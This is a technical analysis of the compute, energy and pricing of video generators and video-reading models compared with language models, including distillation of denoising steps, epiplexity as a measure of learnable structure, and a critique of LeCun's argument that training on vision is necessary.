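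A separate Epoch AI analysis shows the uncertainty better than the list does. For Sora Turbo, a version of Sora that OpenAI released, it uses a range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, with a 10% chance that the true figure is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10²⁵, so on these numbers the odds that Sora Turbo crossed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold are about even.

### An investor's estimate for Sora

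The investment firm Factorial Funds reached a similar figure by a different route. Factorial Funds' *Under The Hood* starts from DiT, a published image generator with 675 million parameters that took about 10²¹ FLOP to train, and scales it up:

- Sora might have 20 billion parameters, or about 30 times as many.
- Its larger dataset might require 4 to 10 times as much training.
- A one-minute video at 24 frames a second has 1,440 frames, or 180 after compression. If half the training data is video and the rest still images, this multiplies the compute by about 90.

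The product is 1.1 to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Factorial Funds translates this into 4,200 to 10,500 H100s running for a month, which holds only if the chips run at peak speed the whole time. At 40% utilisation, the run would need about 10,500 to 26,300 chips.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that every training video lasts a minute, the length of the longest video Sora could make. Movie Gen trained on clips of 4 to 16 seconds, and Seaweed-7B's clips averaged about 8. With 8-second clips, the same calculation gives 1.4 to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below 10²⁵. The estimate could also be too low, because it multiplies compute by the number of frames, which leaves out the extra attention compute that long clips require. Sora may also have trained at a higher resolution than DiT. Factorial Funds calls its figures highly uncertain. They agree with Epoch AI's range, but that range is so wide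 that the agreement is weak evidence for them.

### The gap with language models

The largest language model on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok-3, trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI dates its release to February 2025 and describes it as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Video model | Training FLOP | Grok-3's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| *Open-Sora 2.0*, without Flux | 1.4 × 10²³ | about 3,300 |
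| *Seaweed-7B* | 9.0 × 10²³ | about 510 |
| *Movie Gen* | 1.2–3.0 × 10²⁴ | 150–380 |
| Sora, according to Factorial Funds | 1.1–2.7 × 10²⁵ | 17–42 |
| Sora Turbo, according to Epoch AI | 10²⁴–10²⁶ | 4.6–460 |

By early 2025, the largest language model had used at least a hundred times as much training compute as any video generator with a reasonably firm estimate. It could have used anywhere from about 5 to several hundred times as much as the best closed generators.

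Comparing models from the same company removes some of the differences in resources. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in the same year as Movie Gen, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Meta therefore used about 13 to 32 times as much compute to train its language model as its video generator. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, lies entirely within its range for Sora Turbo, so either model could have used more.

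The gap may have changed since. Epoch AI extrapolated the trend up to that point and projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The training compute used for video generators may also have grown, but the disclosures above are too old to show by how much.

### Video in general models

Most of the compute used to train on video may have gone into general models, where it is hardest to measure. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of compute estimates, quotes Google's statement that Gemini's pretraining data "includes image, audio, and video data". The statement doesn't give the hours of video, the number of video tokens or the share of compute used for video.

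Even a small share of Gemini Ultra's training compute would be large compared with the compute used to train video generators. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the first version of Gemini Ultra took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If 5% of that went to video, it would be 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as all of Movie Gen's training. That would be enough to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 12 million hours of footage, at 100 tokens per second of video. A 0.1% share would be enough for about 230,000 hours.

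How well a general model answers questions about video doesn't reveal the share either. The early plateau in Hwang and colleagues' experiment suggests that a developer can get much of this ability from a fairly small amount of footage. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL could therefore perform about the same on standard tests whether it was trained on a little video or a lot.

If a developer published the number of visual tokens its model processed in pretraining, the model's active parameters and the typical length of a clip, anyone could calculate video's share of the compute in the same way as for Movie Gen. The hours of video alone would not be enough, because the compute for an hour depends on the token rate.

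## What it costs to generate video and to read it

A developer trains a model once but runs it for every clip it generates or video it reads. For a large video generator, the compute used to run the model, called inference compute, can exceed the training compute after a few million clips. Reading a video takes far less compute than generating one, though the total is still substantial for a service that processes millions of videos a day.

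### The compute for one clip

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a series of denoising steps. *Not All Tokens Need 40 Steps* (2026), which proposes a way to skip some of this work, describes the standard method as running every token of the clip through the model at every step. At about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the compute for a clip is

C = 2 × N × n × S × g

where N is the number of parameters, n the number of tokens in the clip, S the number of steps and g the number of times the model runs in each step. Usually g is 2 because of classifier-free guidance, a technique that runs the model once with the user's prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference. This makes the video follow the prompt more closely.

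Meta's Movie Gen has 30 billion parameters and uses 73,728 tokens for a 16-second clip. With 50 steps and guidance, a clip takes

2 × (30 × 10⁹) × 73,728 × 50 × 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The 50-step schedule is a shortened version of a 250-step one. According to *Movie Gen*, the model changes the clip most in the early steps, so Meta kept the first 25 steps and replaced the other 225 with 25 longer ones.

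A 500-token reply from a language model with 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 500 = 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the clip takes about 4,400 times as much. The clip has 147 times as many tokens, and each takes 30 times as much compute because the video model, though it has less than a third of the parameters, processes each token 100 times.

Attention widens the gap because it adds little compute to a short reply but, by the formula from Yin and colleagues, raises the compute for the clip by a factor of about 2.4, to 1.05 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

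A 500-token reply, however, is short for a current language model. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, found that open models averaged 717 tokens in ordinary conversation but 6,988 when they reasoned through a problem. A 7,000-token reply takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which reduces the ratio to about 320 before counting attention.

### Fewer denoising steps

The number of passes is the easiest part of the formula to reduce. In distillation, a developer trains a copy of the finished generator (the student) to match the output of the original (the teacher) in fewer passes. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for both guidance and steps. To eliminate the second pass that guidance adds to each step, the developer gives the student the guidance strength as an input and trains it to produce in one pass what the teacher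 produces in two. To reduce the number of steps, the developer trains the student to cover two of the teacher's steps in one, then repeats the process with the student as the next teacher. Four rounds would reduce 64 steps to 4.

For the Movie Gen example, the effect before attention would be:

| Denoising schedule | Passes | FLOP per clip | Multiple of a 500-token reply | Multiple of a 7,000-token reply |
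|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps with guidance | 100 | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 4,400 | 320 |
| 50 steps, no guidance | 50 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2,200 | 160 |
| 8 steps, no guidance | 8 | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 350 | 25 |
| 4 steps, no guidance | 4 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 180 | 13 |
| 1 step, no guidance | 1 | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 44 | 3 |

Savings of this size look achievable. *GPD* (2026) reports going from 48 steps to 6, and *MobileWan* (2026), which describes a generator for phones, reports good scores with two or three. *Dynamic-in-Few-Step* (2026) combines fewer steps with pruning, which removes parts of the network, and claims a 30-fold speedup for Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Wan. Generators that run the model several times per step to control different aspects of the video can save even more. In one such generator, described in *Avatar V* (2026), distilling both guidance and steps cut inference compute by more than a factor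 of ten.

Cutting the number of steps can easily reduce quality, though. *Generative World Renderer at the Speed of Play* (2026) reports that going straight from 50 steps to 4 made quality substantially worse. The team had to remove guidance first, then reduce the steps gradually, and finally add another training loss to restore fine texture. *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report* (2026) describes going from 50 steps to 8 and stopping the distillation after only 600 training updates, because quality would have started to fall.

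*GPD* and *MobileWan* support their claims with VBench, a set of automated tests of generated video. A good VBench score doesn't show that the distilled model predicts what will happen next as well as the original, which matters more for controlling a robot than for making an advertisement.

Distillation also leaves the number of tokens unchanged. Even a one-step generator would take 44 times as much compute as the short reply, and it would still have to compute attention across the whole clip.

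### Measured energy

In *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) tested how well this kind of formula predicts electricity use. They counted the operations in the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, then ran the model on a single H100, varying one setting at a time.

Their count matches Yin and colleagues' formula for attention. At the model width of 2,048 given in the paper, attention takes about five times as much compute as everything else in a standard 81-frame clip at 1,280 × 720 pixels. Doubling the number of frames multiplies total compute by about 3.7, and doubling both the height and the width multiplies it by about 14. As clips get larger, these factors approach 4 and 16, the values for purely quadratic growth. Compute grows only linearly with the number of steps, since each step repeats the same work.

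The measurements followed these curves closely. The average error in predicted energy was 1.9% when the researchers varied the number of steps, 6.6% when they varied the number of frames and 11.6% when they varied the resolution. Because they estimated the chip's utilisation (45.6%) from the same experiments, the results are a good test of the curves' shape but don't independently test their height.

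They also ran seven open models at their default settings, with 50 prompts each:

| Model | Clip | Steps | Time on one H100 | Energy per clip | Energy per second of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 1.6 s at 512 × 512 | 4 | 0.7 s | 0.14 Wh | 0.09 Wh |
| LTX-Video | 5.0 s at 704 × 512 | 40 | 10 s | 3.7 Wh | 0.7 Wh |
| CogVideoX-2B | 6.1 s at 720 × 480 | 50 | 51 s | 9.7 Wh | 1.6 Wh |
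| CogVideoX-5B | 6.1 s at 720 × 480 | 50 | 2 min | 25 Wh | 4.1 Wh |
| Mochi 1 | 2.8 s at 848 × 480 | 64 | 4 min | 52 Wh | 19 Wh |
| Wan 2.1, 1.3B | 5.4 s at 1,280 × 720 | 50 | 7 min | 91 Wh | 17 Wh |
| Wan 2.1, 14B | 5.4 s at 1,280 × 720 | 50 | 31 min | 415 Wh | 77 Wh |

The nearly 3,000-fold range in energy per clip comes mostly from differences in resolution, length, model size and number of steps. The researchers didn't compare the quality of the videos, so the table can't show which model produces the best video for the energy it uses. They also ran Wan without the optimisations its developers recommend. Reusing intermediate results between steps can improve efficiency by a factor of up to 1.62, and lower-precision arithmetic by a factor of about 1.27.

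The larger Wan model provides a check on the generation formula, which gives 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the model's clip, or 5.8 × 10¹⁷ with attention. The H100 would need about 31% utilisation to reach the higher figure in 31 minutes, which is low but plausible.

Delavande and colleagues report that generating a clip with the smaller Wan model takes about 2,000 times as much energy as generating text. The text figure, 0.047 Wh, comes from a 2024 study but is still about right for chat. Chung and colleagues, who measured 46 models on newer hardware and software, found a mean of 184 joules, or 0.051 Wh, for a conversational reply. But reasoning replies averaged 4,625 joules, which would lower the ratio to about 70.

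Their own video measurements ranged from 26,000 to 1.16 million joules per clip, about 140 to 6,300 times the energy of the average conversational reply and 6 to 250 times that of the average reasoning reply. Tencent's HunyuanVideo used the most energy per clip, four times as much as the larger Wan model, mainly because it generated more pixels. All these figures cover only the graphics chips, which the researchers say account for 50% to 70% of a data centre's energy use.

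Energy is a better guide than FLOP to what a developer pays, because text generation uses hardware less efficiently than video generation does. A language model writes one token at a time, and the chip may spend more time fetching weights from memory than calculating. Serving many users together reduces this problem, and Chung and colleagues found it could cut the energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5. A video generator processes tens of thousands of tokens at once, so it keeps the chip busy even with one user.

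### What companies charge

In August 2026, Google sold video by the second and text by the million tokens:

| Product | List price | Price of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Standard, 720p | $0.40 per second | $6.40 for 16 seconds |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, 720p | $0.10 per second | $1.60 for 16 seconds |
| Veo 3.1 Lite, 720p | $0.05 per second | $0.80 for 16 seconds |
| Gemini Omni Flash, video output | $17.50 per million tokens | $1.62 for 16 seconds |
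| Gemini Omni Flash, text output | $9 per million tokens | $0.0045 for 500 tokens |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text output | $12 per million tokens | $0.006 for 500 tokens |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text or video input | $2 per million tokens | $0.0032 for 16 seconds at 100 tokens a second |

Sixteen seconds of Veo therefore costs about 130 to 1,070 times as much as a 500-token reply from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The price list shows why we can't safely infer from this range that Veo's compute lies between that of a four-step generator and a 50-step one.

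Veo 3.1 Standard costs the same at 720p and 1080p, although 1080p has 2.25 times as many pixels and would normally take more than 2.25 times the compute. Customers pay half price for Gemini requests that can wait, even though the model does the same arithmetic. The price of Gemini 3.7 Flash is due to double on 1 January 2027, which won't change how many FLOP the model uses. Skila AI (2026) reports that Google cut the price of Veo 3.1 Fast from $0.15 to $0.10 a second in April. The cut could reflect a more efficient model or competition.

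Prices per token are also hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output costs six times as much as its input, though both take about the same compute per token, probably partly because the model writes one token at a time, which is slow. Google Cloud charges the same for text and video input to that model, but Google's embedding model, which turns content into numbers for search, costs 60 times as much per token for video as for text. For Omni Flash, Google charges only about twice as much for a video token as for a text token. If each video token went through the model 100 times, the difference would probably be much larger, unless Google was selling the video at a loss. Google may be using very few passes, or the tokens it bills for may not match the tokens the model processes.

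Chip rental rates give a rough idea of how much the price of generated video can differ from the cost of the compute. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the Movie Gen example, including attention, costs about 9 cents per second of video with 50 guided steps and about 0.4 cents with 4 unguided ones. A price of 10 cents per second could therefore be close to the compute cost or more than 25 times as high. Nobody outside Google knows where Veo falls in that range, because Google hasn't disclosed the model's size or number of steps.

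### Reading a video

A model that reads video processes each input token only once. At 100 tokens per second of footage, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to read 16 seconds. The 50-step generator needs about 1,400 times as much compute to make a clip of that length, and the four-step generator needs about 55 times as much. The reading model could read about six hours of footage with the compute the 50-step generator uses on one clip, excluding attention for both reading and generation.

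Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Compute-Optimal Video Vision Language Models*, studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute among the size of the language model, the number of frames and the number of tokens per frame. The language model's share of the compute is twice the product of the three. Adding the vision encoder gives

C = 2T(NV + MW)

where T is the number of frames, N the language model's parameters, V the tokens it receives per frame, M the encoder's parameters and W the number of visual features the encoder produces per frame. Their encoder has 430 million parameters and produces 768 features. With a 7-billion-parameter language model and 50 tokens per frame, it accounts for nearly half the compute, so reducing the tokens further would save much less than it seems. With 100 billion parameters and 100 tokens per frame, the encoder's share is only 3%.

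The researchers finetuned language models of 1, 2.8 and 7.5 billion parameters on video questions and descriptions, and tested each on eight benchmarks. In one set of experiments, they started with the largest model, 32 frames and 196 tokens per frame, and reduced model size, frame count or tokens per frame one at a time. In another, they held inference compute at about 2, 5, 15 or 30 trillion FLOP per video and varied the combination of the three. At the highest budget, for instance, the largest model could read 16 frames with 81 tokens each or 38 frames with 9 each. They fitted a formula to roughly 100 runs to predict the best combinations in between.

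The best allocation increased all three factors together. Raising compute from 15 to 30 trillion FLOP by adding frames and tokens barely helped the 1-billion-parameter model but clearly improved the 7.5-billion-parameter one. On average, adding frames helped more than adding tokens per frame, though this depended on the task. Extra frames were most useful for questions about long videos, while extra tokens per frame were more useful on a benchmark of fine-grained perception. With more finetuning data, the best allocation shifted towards a smaller language model and a more detailed representation of the video.

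These results are a weak guide to the largest commercial models. With 30 trillion FLOP, a model with 100 billion active parameters could read only one frame at 100 tokens. The fitted formula was also off by more than 3 points out of 100 on some benchmarks when the researchers used one set of experiments to predict the other.

FLOP counts may also understate the resources needed to read video. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen models used 1.3 to 15 times as much energy per token for inputs that included video as for text alone. In the case they examined, the GPU was often idle while the CPU prepared the frames, so a faster GPU would have made little difference.

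### Why inference matters for pretraining

Pretraining and inference use the same kinds of chips, so a developer that expects heavy demand for video has to set aside chips it could have used for training. Movie Gen took 1.2 to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and uses 1.05 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per clip, so generating 1.1 to 2.9 million clips would take as much compute as training the model. Four-step distillation would raise the number of clips to between 29 and 71 million. A language model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would have to generate 60 billion 500-token replies before its inference compute matched its training compute.

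Even reading video can take a lot of compute at scale. Wang and colleagues estimate that running a model for one month could take 340 times as much compute as finetuning it. They assume that a developer finetunes on 1 million videos and then processes 34 million a day, the number people uploaded to TikTok each day in 2024. That makes 1.02 billion videos in 30 days, or 1,020 times the number used for finetuning. Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so the compute ratio is 1,020/3 = 340.

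That comparison counts only the compute for finetuning, not pretraining. Suppose the service uses a 10-billion-parameter model that took 6 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain, and processes each video as 32 frames of 196 tokens. A month of serving then takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, excluding the vision encoder, or roughly a fifth of the pretraining compute. Total serving compute would exceed pretraining compute in the fifth month, which strengthens the case for pretraining a smaller model for longer.

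The pressure to reduce computation is greater for a robot that chooses its actions by generating video of what might happen next. Suppose it generates 100 one-second videos of possible futures for each decision, using a model like Movie Gen. With 50 guided steps, this takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP excluding attention, or nearly two hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation. Using four unguided steps would cut the time to under five minutes, and also shrinking the frames to 256 × 256 pixels would cut it to about half a minute. The robot could use more chips or consider fewer futures, but it would have to repeat the computation for each decision.

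Predicting something simpler than pixels can take much less compute. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how a 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's cube would look after each of nine moves, with only three of its faces visible. Their best-trained video model, with 1 billion parameters, got every visible sticker right in 83.7% of the frames they checked. A model with 2.8 million parameters that predicted the sticker colours directly was right 99.9% of the time after 20 moves, and took almost 8,000 times less compute to train. It would also take far less compute to run, because it has about 360 times fewer parameters and doesn't generate pictures.

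The researchers could describe the cube as a short list of colours because they had programmed it. A robot in a kitchen has no such list, so it would first have to learn a compact description of the scene, as V-JEPA 2 does from video.

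## What counts as useful information in video

The Rubik's cube experiment shows that a video can be much larger than its useful content. The three visible faces of a 2 × 2 × 2 cube have twelve stickers, each in one of six colours, so recording everything a solver could see takes at most about 31 bits. Storing even a small picture of the cube takes thousands of bits. Any comparison of the information in video and text therefore needs a stated measure, such as file size, unpredictability, the structure a model can extract, or the gain on a task.

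### Four measures

A video's file size is the number of bits needed to store it at a chosen quality. A codec reduces this number by leaving out what stays the same between frames, rounding values off, and giving the shortest codes to the most common values. *Compression Tells Intelligence* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that codecs traditionally aim to keep the pixels accurate, while developers design visual tokens to keep what matters for a task and to save computation. Epoch AI puts a second of high-definition video at about 0.2 megabytes, or 1.6 million bits. The three tokens of speech from the same second take about 100 bits as plain text.

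Unpredictability per token is the average loss, in bits, of a model that predicts each token from the tokens before it. The loss on a single token, also called its surprise, is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1,000 gives about 10 bits. Random noise has the highest unpredictability per token.

Extractable structure is what a learner with limited compute can get out of the data and keep. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define it formally and call it epiplexity. Take all the programs that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a compute limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

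|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the expected length of the data after the program helps compress it. The epiplexity is the length of the program that minimizes the sum of the two. The compressed data is the part that still looks random to a learner with that much compute. The program includes a pattern only if describing it takes fewer bits than it saves, so neither pure noise nor an endlessly repeated picture has much epiplexity.

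Nobody can search all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training runs. Their simpler method takes the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss starts 2 bits per token above its final value and falls in a straight line over a billion tokens, the model has absorbed about a billion bits. If the loss drops to its final value almost immediately, the model has absorbed very little. This method usually gives a figure several times higher than their more rigorous one, but the two methods rank datasets in mostly the same order.

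They tried the measure on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. One rule makes a repeating pattern, which the models learned almost immediately. Another makes patterns so irregular that the models learned nothing. On data from a third, the loss kept falling throughout training, and the models learned a lot of structure. The three rules are about equally short, so the length of the program that made the data is a poor predictor of how much a model can learn from it.

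If V video tokens raise a model's score on a task as much as T extra text tokens would, the exchange rate is T/V text tokens per video token. Both kinds of token take about the same compute, so video is the better use of compute only if the rate is above 1, or above 2 if attention doubles the compute for the video tokens. At 100 tokens a second, an hour of video would have to teach the model as much as 360,000 tokens of text, or about three novels, to reach a rate of 1.

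The exchange rate matters most to a developer, but it is the hardest of these quantities to measure. It differs for every task, changes with the amount of text the model has already been trained on, and can be negative if video training damages the ability being measured.

### How surprising a visual token is

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-TokenCom*, measured the surprise in image tokens while designing a way to send pictures over poor wireless links. Their tokenizer turns a 256 × 256 image into 256 tokens from a dictionary of 16,384, so each token can carry at most 14 bits. They ran 1,000 photographs through three pretrained image generators, telling each generator what the photograph showed. The average surprise was 11.42 bits per token for the smallest generator, 11.22 for the middle one and 8.09 for the largest. The largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, also appears to use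 a different tokenizer, so size may not fully explain its lower figure.

Without the label, the averages rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 bits. Knowing that a picture shows a golden retriever gives a person most of what they would want from it, but makes the picture barely easier to predict.

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 2.8 bits per text token, of which 2.4 would remain even for a perfect model. An image token is therefore roughly three to four times as surprising as a text token.

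Much of this gap comes from how well context predicts words. *Analyzing the Language of Visual Tokens* (Chan, Corona and colleagues, 2024) found a small gap when it measured only how often each token occurs, ignoring order: 10.7 bits for visual tokens and 8.9 for natural language. The paper also fitted the same kind of grammar to English photo captions and to the visual tokens of photographs. Converted into bits, the remaining uncertainty was about 4.7 per token for the captions and 9.4 for the images. This comparison benefits from using one method for both, but captions are short and formulaic, which makes them easier to predict than most text.

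All of these figures are only roughly comparable:

- A text token covers about four characters, while an image token covers a patch of picture that the tokenizer has already simplified.
- A weaker model finds the same data more surprising, and the image generators are far smaller than leading language models.
- Most of the measurements use still images, whereas in video the previous frame gives away much of the next one.

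The last difference could reverse the comparison. In the scaling laws that Finzi and colleagues collected, the unavoidable surprise is 4.8 to 6.1 bits for image tokens from two compressed formats, but only 1.7 bits for video tokens, which is less than for text. The image and video laws date from 2020, so modern tokenizers may give quite different values. The measure doesn't directly apply to diffusion models, because they don't assign probabilities to tokens.

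### Cheap bits and useful bits

Training a model with 10 billion parameters takes 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. If a text token carries 3 bits of surprise, that is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per bit. At 8 to 11 bits per token, images take 5.5 to 7.5 × 10⁹ FLOP per bit, about a third as much. A model trained on still frames from video, such as Emu3.5, may therefore process more bits for the same compute than one trained on text.

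Counting only structure gives a very different result. From the scaling laws, Finzi and colleagues derive the epiplexity of a dataset of D tokens for a learner with unlimited compute:

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1 − β)

The exponent β describes how fast the loss falls as the data grows, and D₀ is a constant for each kind of data. A high β means the model needs relatively little data to learn most of what it is going to learn. β is 0.285 for text and 0.718 for video. For a trillion tokens, the formula gives about 90 billion bits of structure in text and 7.5 billion in video.

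Dividing these totals by the number of tokens allows a comparison with the training compute:

| Data | Surprise per token | FLOP per bit of surprise | Structure per token | FLOP per bit of structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.4 bits | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.090 bits | 6.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Images, as 32 × 32 tokens | 4.8 bits | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.014 bits | 4.3 × 10¹² |
| Video, as 16 × 16 × 16 tokens | 1.7 bits | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | 0.0075 bits | 8.0 × 10¹² |

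Image tokens take half as much compute as text per bit of surprise but more than six times as much per bit of structure. These particular video tokens take more compute than text by both measures. A video tokenizer whose tokens carried 8 bits or more would take little compute per bit of surprise, but could still take a lot per bit of structure if most of the extra bits were noise.

At these average rates, an hour of video at 100 tokens a second contains about 2,700 bits of structure, and its transcript contains about 970. Training on the video takes 33 times as much compute as training on the transcript but provides less than three times as much structure.

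The exact ratios are not very reliable. The formula assumes unlimited compute, so applying it to a 10-billion-parameter model is a simplification. It also treats any loss below the level where the fitted curve flattens out as noise, though a larger model might find structure there that the models of 2020 missed. The results also depend on the tokenizer, since Finzi and colleagues found much more epiplexity in images represented as compressed tokens than as raw pixels. The ranking of text above visual data is somewhat more reliable. It also held when Finzi's team assumed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and in their small experiments, where more than 99% of the information in a set of tiny images was random.

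Even a bit that captures real structure may be useless for a given task. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Models that saw the position first had to work out the moves from it, which is harder and gave higher epiplexity. After further training, these models were clearly better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but only about as good at solving chess puzzles. Epiplexity alone therefore can't determine the exchange rate, which depends on what a model has learned and not just how much.

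### Four hours of footage

An hour-long static shot of an empty room contains roughly as much structure as one photograph. The file is small because the codec has almost nothing to store after the first frame. At a fixed rate of 100 tokens a second, the hour still becomes 360,000 tokens, and the later ones are almost perfectly predictable. An adaptive tokenizer would need far fewer.

Video of leaves in the wind is the opposite case, with a large file and content that is hard to predict. A model can't predict the position of every leaf, but it can learn how branches sway and how a gust crosses a tree. Similarly, Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic system, and found that it couldn't predict the state far ahead but did learn the butterfly-shaped region in which the states lie. Once a model has learned such regularities, more hours of leaves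 add mostly noise. An adaptive tokenizer like InfoTok would still use many tokens on the leaves, because they are hard to reconstruct. That makes sense for a video generator, but a model that only needs to detect wind would need far fewer tokens.

In a filmed lecture, most of the structure is in the words and slides. The transcript takes 10,800 tokens, and forty slides take another 44,800 at 1,120 tokens each, Gemini's default for a still image. The footage takes 360,000 tokens, more than six times the combined total, and what it adds is mainly a view of a person standing at a lectern. If the transcript and slides are already in the training data, the exchange rate for the footage is probably close to zero on most tasks. A proof worked out on a blackboard might be an exception, because the order in which the lecturer writes and points can help explain the argument.

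A repair filmed without speech may be similar to the lecture in file size and surprise, but it has no transcript. To predict what the mechanic will do next, a model has to infer what she has noticed and what she is trying to fix, neither of which is directly visible. Finzi and colleagues studied a simple version of this problem with random sequences of symbols. They gave models some of the probabilities behind each sequence and hid the rest. The models learned to estimate the hidden probabilities from the sequence, although the program that generated the data did not estimate anything. They learned more structure this way than when they were given all of the probabilities or none of them.

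The exchange rate for the repair video could be high for controlling a robot and perhaps for answering written questions about machinery, but it would be about zero for contract law. It would also be lower if the training data already included a good repair manual. A model trained to predict pixels could still use most of its capacity to predict the reflections in the chrome.

### What a four-year-old has seen

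The best-known argument for training on video comes from Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research lab and is a co-author of V-JEPA 2. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared a language model's training data with what a small child has seen. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at 2 bytes each.
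2. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours.
3. The optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, so about 10¹⁵ bytes have reached the child's brain, some 50 times as much as the model's text.
4. Children learn most of what they know about the physical world from this kind of input and not from language.
5. A system that trains only on text will therefore never reach human-level intelligence.

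The number of hours is reasonable, at 11 a day, but the bandwidth is doubtful. In later talks LeCun assumed about 2 million nerve fibres carrying one byte a second each, a tenth of the earlier figure. This lower figure is consistent with *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), which extrapolated from guinea pigs to estimate that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. It brings the child's total to about 10¹⁴ bytes. Text datasets have meanwhile grown to tens of trillions of tokens, so the two amounts are now about equal. LeCun can still point out that the child took in this data in only four years, while a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read the text.

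A more serious problem is that the argument compares something close to file size. The child's experience is small when counted in tokens. At 100 tokens a second, 16,000 hours is 5.8 billion tokens. Even at Movie Gen's rate, it is about 270 billion tokens, and training a 10-billion-parameter model on that many would take 1.6 × 10²² FLOP excluding attention, under 3% of the example budget. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and it has nothing like a four-year-old's understanding. Either the child's brain is a much better learner, or the child gets something from acting in the world that video doesn't contain. In both cases, more video alone wouldn't close the gap.

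Critics usually object first that visual data is redundant. Most of what reaches the eye in one second was already there the second before, so the number of bytes greatly overstates how much there is to learn. LeCun replies that self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts one part of the data from another, works only because data is redundant. A stream with no redundancy would be indistinguishable from noise. He is right, but the byte count is still an overstatement, because redundancy helps only while the model is learning the pattern. After that, each repetition uses compute and teaches the model nothing. The scaling laws above suggest that models reach this point sooner with video than with text.

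Another objection is that text is experience that people have already condensed. People had to see many fires before anyone could write that water makes an oil fire worse. A model that reads that sentence learns this without having to extract it from footage. Epiplexity accounts for this, because a learner with limited compute can get information from other people's thinking that it couldn't have worked out for itself.

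The reply is that people mostly write down what their readers don't already know. Few books explain that a cup slides along when someone pushes the table it stands on. LeCun used a similar example in an earlier interview with Fridman, in 2022, and predicted that language models would never learn it from text. Later models answered such questions correctly, which suggests that text contains more everyday physics than he expected, if only in scattered hints. But describing what will happen to a cup is much easier than catching it, and text contains little about how hard to grip or when to let go. The objection is stronger for reasoning in words than for physical skill.

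The most direct evidence against the claim that intelligence depends on visual data comes from blind children, who learn to speak, reason and find their way around without any of the 10¹⁴ bytes. *Language and Experience* (Landau and Gleitman, 1985) describes a blind girl who even used the word "look" sensibly, taking it to mean exploring with her hands. When someone asked her to look up, she raised them.

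A defender of LeCun can answer that blind children still touch, hear and move, so they show only that other senses can replace vision, not that text alone is enough. That seems correct, and it leaves a weaker version of the argument, that human-level understanding of the physical world may need some contact with that world. But this gives little support to training on internet video, because blind and sighted children both act and feel the results, while a model trained on recorded video does neither.

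### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun thinks models shouldn't predict pixels, because most of the detail in a video is impossible to predict and models waste capacity trying. V-JEPA 2 predicts representations instead, in an attempt to capture only the useful information, such as the swaying of a branch but not the position of each leaf.

The method mainly reduces what the model has to learn. Each token that goes through the encoder still takes the same compute per parameter. The method also selects for predictable information, which isn't quite the same as useful information. A channel's logo in the corner of the screen is perfectly predictable but of little use. When a video shows a die being rolled, the viewer may care only about the number that comes up, which is unpredictable.

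Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2, whose largest encoder has about 1 billion parameters, on 22 million videos and images. Most of the training used 16-frame clips at 256 × 256 pixels, and only the last phase used longer, higher-resolution clips. The published schedule of 252,000 steps, with about 3,000 clips per step, implies roughly 2.2 trillion tokens and, by the 6ND rule, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Masking lowers the actual compute relative to this estimate and attention raises it, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. Movie Gen used around a hundred times as much compute.

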